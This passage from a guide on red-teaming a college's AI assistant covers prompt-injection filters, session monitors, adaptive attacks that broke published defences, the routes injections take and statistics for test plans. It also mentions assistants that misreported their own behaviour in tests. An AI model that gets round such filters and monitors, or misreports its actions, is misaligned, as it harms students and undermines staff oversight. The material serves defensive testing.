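Adding filters increases false positives. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which describes a public contest in attacking an email assistant, tested four of the contest's defences on 1,000 ordinary emails. Individually, the defences flagged between 0% and 5.7% of the emails. When all the defences ran together, an email was blocked if any one of them flagged it, and the false-positive rate rose to 10%.

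### Why most flags could be false

A filter's usefulness as evidence depends on how common attacks are. Suppose students send the college assistant 10,000 messages and 1% of them are attacks. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has published the real share for a service like this. With Prompt Guard's rates from the main comparison:

- of 100 attacks, it flags about 62
- of 9,900 innocent messages, it flags about 356.

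Only about 15% of the flagged messages would be attacks. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

where *a* is the share of messages that are attacks, *d* is the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* is the false positive rate. In Maiorano's test set, where 77% of the messages were attacks, 98% of Prompt Guard's flags were correct. The filter and its error rates are the same in both cases. For even half of the flags to be correct, about 5.5% of all messages would have to be attacks.

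The college should therefore treat these flags with the same caution as a guard's flags on graded work. Reporting students only after several flags would not help, because false flags aren't spread randomly among students. Someone who writes about injection every week for a security module could collect flags faster than a classmate trying to cheat. Even if the errors were random, a student who sent 20 innocent messages would have about a 52% chance of at least one flag.

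A refusal should allow for the possibility that the student meant no harm. Maiorano's tutor tells the student that the request appears to ask for a complete solution, and offers to work through the problem step by step. This accuses no one, and an honest student still gets help. An administrative refusal should likewise point to the ordinary enrolment page or a named office. Shire and Kim point out that a message blocked at the filter never reaches the model, so the model cannot clear up a misunderstanding. For lower-risk requests, the college could instead pass a flagged message to the model with the tools that take actions switched off, so that the student would still get an answer and a mistaken flag would do much less harm.

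Staff could not read every flag closely. At two minutes each, the 418 flags in the example would take about 14 hours. They would do better to start with flags that came just before a refused tool call or an attempt to reach another person's record. Reviewers also need to see the surrounding conversation, since a sentence that looks like an attack may be a quotation from a set text. If the college suspects misconduct, it should rely on what the student wrote and did and not use the filter's score.

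### Watching a whole session

A student whose message gets blocked can reword it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 38% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five would pass would be about 91%. The true figure is probably lower because one student's attempts are likely to resemble each other, but checks on single messages still miss repeated attempts and gradual escalation.

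Maiorano's session monitor counts consecutive blocks and measures the time between messages. Too many blocks can lead to a temporary limit or a forced pause, and unusually rapid messages can prompt a review. This should slow down a student trying one wording after another. The study did not test this, because each test message was sent on its own and the monitor blocked nothing.

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, gives a simple way to combine the results of a pattern filter over a conversation. An average doesn't work, because four messages that each score 0.5 still average 0.5 and stay below a blocking threshold of 0.7. Corll starts from the highest single score and adds to it:

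score = highest score + 0.45 × share of messages that match a pattern + 0.15 × (number of pattern categories − 1)

Further additions cover rising scores and near-identical retries. The four messages now score 0.95, so the software blocks the conversation. A conversation with one weak match in four messages scores about 0.41 and continues.

On 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.20% of harmless conversations, including some role play and creative writing. Corll built nearly all the attacks from sentences in the categories that the patterns cover, which favours the method. If 1% of conversations were attacks, these rates would still produce about 119 false alarms and 91 correct ones in every 10,000 conversations. The method caught none of the attacks in two other collections, which used innocuous language and included conversations that escalate gradually.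 A tutor is likely to fail through this kind of gradual escalation, moving from hints to an outline to working code.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, try to detect gradual change by tracking how far the conversation has moved from its starting point, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model is refusing less often. For education, they suggest measuring how far the conversation moves from the help the teacher allows. When it drifts towards a full solution, the tutor could ask for the student's own attempt or return to questions and hints. This suits a school better than blocking, since a student who gradually comes to ask for too much may not be attempting an attack.

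They have not tested this on tutoring conversations, and their other results show that such a monitor can easily go wrong. Two versions with thresholds set on their own artificial conversations flagged 80% and 100% of ordinary public chats. After they reset the thresholds using those chats, one version flagged none of them and still caught every attack in the artificial test. But a version with a threshold set on artificial data caught only about 21% of attacks written by people. The paper also gives one false alarm rate as 0% in the text and 60% in a table. A college that wants this kind of monitor would need to set it up with its own conversations, including long, meandering ones from honest students.

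Mishra and colleagues recommend responding in stages, beginning with a warning and a request to clarify, then adding confirmations or a stricter model, and ending the session only if the risk continues. The college assistant could withdraw the enrolment tool at an early stage while still answering questions. As with approval requests, the limits should apply to the student rather than to the conversation or the network connection, which a whole class may share. Maiorano plans to measure how often such a monitor is right, how many false alarms it causes per session and how long it takes to step in. A college could collect the same figures during a trial in which the monitor only records what it would have done.

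## Testing the whole service

To learn how often an attack gets past its model, filter and monitor together, a college has to attack the finished service and count how many attempts succeed. It can't work out this rate from the model's published score, the filter's error rates and a similar monitor's results in someone else's experiment, because those figures come from different attacks, none of which involved the college's own prompts, files or enrolment rules.

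### Five steps

1. Name the forbidden effects in terms that the college's systems can confirm. "The assistant is manipulated" is too vague to test, but "an enrolment changes and the student didn't ask for it" is specific enough.
2. Build a copy of the service with invented students. It needs the same model, settings, prompts, filters, monitor and file-conversion software as the real one, while its messages go to dummy mailboxes. Each invented student should have a few details that appear nowhere else, such as a made-up phone number, so that staff can trace a leak.
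3. For each effect, write a check that compares the copy's records, mailboxes and calendars before and after the conversation.
4. Run published attack suites and ordinary student requests on the same version of the service, and report the two results together. An assistant that refuses everything would resist every attack.
5. Repeat the test after any change of model, prompt or tool, including a change that the supplier makes.

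Testers should report the results for each effect separately. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post by technical staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes five attacks on an agent built on a 2024 Claude model. They ranged in severity from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying the user's five largest files to the attacker, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but some attacks worked far more often than others, and the average did not measure the likely damage. A college would have the same problem if it averaged the results of attacks that leak homework answers with those of attacks that drop students' courses.

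A result of zero successful injections also means nothing if the assistant could never have carried out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo checks for this by giving the agent that goal as an ordinary request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains. The college can run the same check with its safeguards off. If the assistant can't drop a course even when the student asks it to, a broken tool is probably the reason no injection dropped one.

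Testers should test the monitor separately, with no model involved, as Aljumaily and colleagues did. They send it every forbidden tool call they can think of and confirm that it blocks each one. This shows what would happen if an injection had complete control of the model, and the test is very easy to repeat.

### Checking records instead of replies

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) evaluates an attack by inspecting the simulated mailboxes, bank accounts and calendars after the agent has finished. It does not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that redirects the agent might redirect the judge too.

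The agent's own account is no more reliable. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* relied on server logs because assistants had misreported their own behaviour in two earlier tests. Searching replies for a telltale word can also mislead. In *第二週回顧* ("second week in review"), a post on a Taiwanese developer site, Eric (2026) tried ten kinds of attack on a small document summariser. One reply contained the marker meant to reveal a successful attack, but the model had only quoted it while refusing, so an automatic search would have counted the refusal as a successful attack.

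Some effects appear only in text and leave no trace in a database, such as a finished solution in a tutor's reply or a false sentence in a message the student requested. Somebody has to read the text to find them. Software can pick out likely cases, provided that staff also read a random sample of the rest.

Readers should note whether the reply would have alerted the student. A student who notices something odd can ring the registrar the same day, but may not learn of the dropped course until weeks later if the summary looks normal. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports on a contest in which attackers made more than 272,000 attempts to redirect an agent without the user noticing, and succeeded against every model in the contest.

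### What the published suites measure

AgentDojo pairs each of its 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same setting. The 40 office tasks and 6 office goals give 240 cases, for example, and the four settings together give 629. By June 2026 the environment had grown to more than 900 combinations. It reports three figures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it
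- utility under attack, the share of cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing harmful
- targeted attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The second figure shows whether an attack can stop the service from working even when it fails to redirect the agent. Most of the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested in 2024 lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack. They also found that weaker models could look more secure because they were not capable enough to finish the attacker's task, which is another reason to report all three figures.

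Other suites place the agent in more or less realistic conditions, as Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, describe.

| Suite | How it tests an agent | Use and limits for a college |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Full tasks, with tools that change a simulated system | A good model for the college's own checks |
| InjecAgent | One prepared tool result containing an attack | Covers many attacker goals, but not whether the agent can plan or finish a job |
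| Agent Security Bench (ASB) | Agents with tools in ten kinds of application | Covers more subjects than AgentDojo |
| AgentDyn | Open-ended tasks that depend on what the agent reads | Exposes safeguards that also block legitimate instructions |

These suites mostly come with fixed attack texts. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks, but many people run only the attacks that come with it. Some models now easily resist its ready-made attack. It succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of the cases that Ma and colleagues ran without any defence, so any filter added to that model would seem to work almost perfectly.

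Public suites can also contain errors. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing and extending AgentDojo, and added attack goals such as mass data theft and personalised phishing. A college should check a few failures and a few passes by hand before it trusts the totals.

### What an education version would have to add

Neither AgentDojo nor AgentDyn includes a school or college setting, and AgentDojo's user is always honest. Developers sometimes leave out dishonest users on purpose. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it no longer reports the part of one benchmark in which the user types the attack, because that section of the card covers attacks by third parties. An education suite would most need tests in which the user is the attacker, with conversations of at least ten or fifteen turns. Some should begin with an ordinary task that the assistant completes, since agents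 in the retail tests gave in to attacks more often after completing one.

The suite would also need its own effects and materials, including solutions to assessed work, classmates' records, invented approvals, essays containing requests for a better mark, shared project files and forum posts. Testers could follow the format of Howard's pair of quizzes, one of which had a hidden question, by giving the assistant a clean file and an altered copy. Any consistent difference in what the assistant does must come from the alteration.

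Legitimate test requests should vary in how much they leave to the agent. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by this. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the ready-made attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let a document, such as a to-do list, determine the action. Where the user named the action, it succeeded in 43.3% or 63.9% of cases, depending on whether the request also supplied the details. Students will ask for both "move me to the Thursday seminar" and "do whatever is left on our checklist", and a college that tests only the first kind of request will measure a lower attack success rate than one that tests both.

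The test also has to deliver attacks by every route through which outsiders' text can reach the agent. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with the same attack texts in a tool's results and, separately, in the description that tells the model what the tool does. Gemini 3 Flash followed 8.8% of the attacks in tool results and 74.6% of those in tool descriptions, while GPT-4.1 followed 54.9% and 6.8% respectively. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was more resistant depended on the route, so a buyer who tested only one route could easily have picked the model that was worse on the other.

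The typical model had little hidden weakness of this kind, as testing only tool results understated the higher of the two rates by a median of 1.4 points. The average was larger, mostly because of two models, and the college can't know in advance whether it has chosen one of them. A classmate can't attack through tool descriptions if the college writes them all itself, but the descriptions in somebody else's Canvas plug-in are outside text and belong in the test.

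Sakib and colleagues could attribute the difference to the route because they changed nothing else. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), which draws on a 14-model study, presents a method that also isolates single variables and uses adaptive attacks. A college can easily isolate a variable by changing only the filter, or only the model, between two runs, so that it knows which change made the difference.

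### Why fixed attacks mislead

A static test uses fixed attack texts, while an adaptive test adjusts the texts to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive tests to 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaking. The reported attack success rate for most of them had been near zero. The adaptive attacks broke all 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

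Spotlighting, and repeating the user's request after untrusted text, let as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeed, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. For a version of SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Prompt Guard and 71% of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters. On a selection of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

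Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so they didn't limit computing power and gave the automated attacker access to the filters' confidence scores. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, a group that includes most students.

*AutoDojo* tests attacks closer to what a determined outsider could carry out. Its automated attacker receives feedback only on whether each attempt worked, has no information about which defence is in place, and can refine its attack over six rounds. Ma and colleagues ran it against ten defences and five models. The table shows the results for four of the defences on GPT-4o-mini.

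| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (a filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (removes injected text) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (limits tool calls to a plan) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's score against fixed attacks would have looked perfect on its own, but PIGuard and ProtectAI each reduced completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. Results also depended on the model. For example, the adaptive attack succeeded only 4.6% of the time against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

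Defences that restrict tool calls were more robust. The adaptive attack succeeded against Progent in 7.7% of cases on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, although it usually reduced task completion the most. The Progent result is consistent with the small re-test by Narisetty and colleagues, in which an adaptive attack did no better against Progent than the standard ones. None of the 12 broken defences was a reference monitor, so their failures don't directly show that reference monitors would fail too, but a good score against static attacks is also weak evidence of robustness.

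Old attacks are a particularly poor test of an updated model. In CAISI's test, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time against the updated Claude model, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Testers from the US and UK governments then developed new attacks for that model on one group of tasks and tried them on another. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an AI coding agent that scored 0.00% in a commissioned test. A researcher then broke it in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

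A college therefore needs both static and adaptive tests. The static suite is cheap and repeatable, and it will catch a filter that someone accidentally switched off. For the adaptive tests, the college should hire experienced testers, give them full details of the defences and confine them to the copy. If a supplier advertises an adaptive test, the college should ask what "adaptive" means. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that some researchers use the word for an attacker who knows the defence, and others for one who keeps trying and learns from the results.

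### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

A study by He and colleagues found that the size of an attack collection can be misleading, so a supplier that cites it may not have answered these doubts. The researchers ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. One tool collected 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. They then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen.

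At worst, attacks succeeded in 47.5% of cases against the copy trained on the larger collection, compared with 27.5% against the other. The larger collection also produced the more vulnerable model in two of the three other comparisons. The researchers think the tools had found a few strategies that worked and then reworded them thousands of times. To check, they measured how well the strategies collected so far accounted for a separate set of attacks. For both tools, this measure stopped improving early, while the collections kept growing.

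The 47.5% and 27.5% represent only 19 and 11 tasks out of 40. The researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The researchers also built a rival tool that rewards new strategies, so they had a reason to look for this weakness. The experiment concerns training, but the same problem would affect a test. If 5,000 test attacks are all versions of one idea, a model that has learned to ignore that idea will pass them all.

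AgentDojo's 629 cases contain only 27 attacker goals and often use a single style of attack. A buyer should ask how many different strategies, goals and routes a test covers, which matters much more than the number of attacks.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the college runs 300 different attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no successes would be

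(1 − *p*)^300

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. At the usual 95% confidence, the college can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. After *n* trials without a success, the upper limit is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials.

The upper limit on the attack success rate rises if some attacks succeed. To rule out a rate above 1%, the college needs 299 trials if no attacks succeed, 473 if one does, or 628 if two do.

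All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks that the service will face. Running 60 scenarios five times each gives 300 results, but five runs of one scenario will tend to agree. If they always agreed, the college would have only 60 independent trials, and the upper limit would be 4.9%. The college therefore learns more from new scenarios than from repeat runs. No number of trials covers a kind of attack that nobody included, so the college has to report the adaptive test separately, alongside the count.

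Repeating the test until the service passes can also mislead the college. A service with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If the college runs the test five times, with new attacks each time and no changes to the service, the chance of at least one clean result is about 22%. After a failed test, the college should have the service repaired and then test it again with attacks that the repair team hasn't seen.

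### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each injection attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 9.5%. In one evening, those attempts could come from a single student or from 20 students who each try once.

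Real attempts are not independent, as the next table shows by comparing the formula's prediction with published results. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a Gray Swan test that Narisetty and colleagues cite, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from Anthropic's test of an agent operating a graphical interface.

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
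| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five attacks | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 57.1% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts but inaccurate for a hundred or more. If the attempts against Opus 4.6 had been independent, as the formula assumes, the attack success rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts. Reaching that rate took up to 200, even though the attacker could learn from each failure.

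This is probably because some attacks are much harder than others. For the 200-attempt figure, Anthropic counted an attack goal as achieved if any attempt at it worked. Its percentages fit a test with 14 goals, of which the attacker achieved 11 without safeguards and 8 with them. The attacker probably achieved the easy goals early and never achieved the remaining three, even without safeguards. The safeguards' benefit would then be a difference of only three goals, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Anthropic adds that its attacker was strong and its scenarios were simplified, and it expects lower attack success rates in real use.

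The two patterns would cause different problems at a college. One assistant might fail at random in 0.5% of attempts, whatever the request, while another fails every time on one kind of request in 200 and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 0.5%. A student who tries the same request 20 times has a 9.5% chance of making the first assistant fail at least once, but still only a 0.5% chance with the second. But once somebody finds a request that makes the second assistant fail, it will work for the whole class.

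A report of test results should give the share of individual attack attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. It should also list the scenarios in which attacks succeed repeatedly, because these are the most dangerous and usually the easiest to investigate.

### A test plan for the college assistant

This plan assumes the narrower tools, the monitor and the confirmation screens described earlier. The numbers are a starting point, and a school with younger pupils may want stricter ones.

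| Forbidden effect | Evidence | Attack trials | Release only if | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's record or file opens | Access logs | 300 | No successes | Data protection officer |
| An enrolment changes without a request or against the rules | Enrolment database | 300 | No successes | Registrar |
| Private data leaves the college | Outgoing messages and web requests | 300 | No successes | Data protection officer |
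| The assistant sends a message or changes a booking without a request | Mailboxes and calendars | 300 | At most 2 successes | Head of student services |
| A message or reply contains a planted falsehood | Two staff read the text | 100 | At most 3 successes | Head of student services |
| The assistant gives a finished solution to assessed work | Two teachers read the conversation | 200 | At most 4 successes | Head of teaching |

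Each trial uses a different scenario, and together the scenarios cover every route in the inventory. In the last row, each trial is a conversation of up to 15 turns, and half of these conversations begin with an ordinary task. People should write some of the student messages, because a weak simulated student can make a tutor look far safer than it is.

The last three limits allow for true rates of up to about 2%, 8% and 5%. The college can tolerate these higher rates because a student sees each message before it goes out, and a leaked solution does less damage than a leaked record. For the first three effects, 300 clean trials are not enough on their own, because a true rate of 1% would mean about one success a week if students and outsiders made 100 attacks a week. The monitor and the record system must also refuse every forbidden call that testers send them directly.

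After the counted trials, two outside testers are given full details of the copy's defences and spend five days attacking it. If they achieve any of the first three effects, the release is stopped. The college judges their other findings by how easily a student could repeat them.

On the same version, the assistant attempts 200 legitimate requests, including vague ones, uploaded forms that contain real instructions, questions from a computer security course and messages in the languages that students use. It must complete at least 190. If it completes exactly 190, its true completion rate is probably between roughly 91% and 97%. The assistant then repeats the 200 requests with an attack somewhere in the material it reads, and must complete at least 170 without a forbidden effect.

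Reading takes the most staff time. Two people read each of the 300 texts and conversations, which takes about 100 hours in total at ten minutes per reading. The other checks run automatically, so the college can repeat them after every change. Staff repeat the reading when the model or a prompt changes, or when a new tool brings in text.

Each person signs for the effects they would have to put right, and any of them can refuse. If the service admits students under 18, the safeguarding lead signs as well. The supplier provides information but doesn't sign. The form records the exact model, settings, prompts and tools, and the approval lapses when any of these changes.
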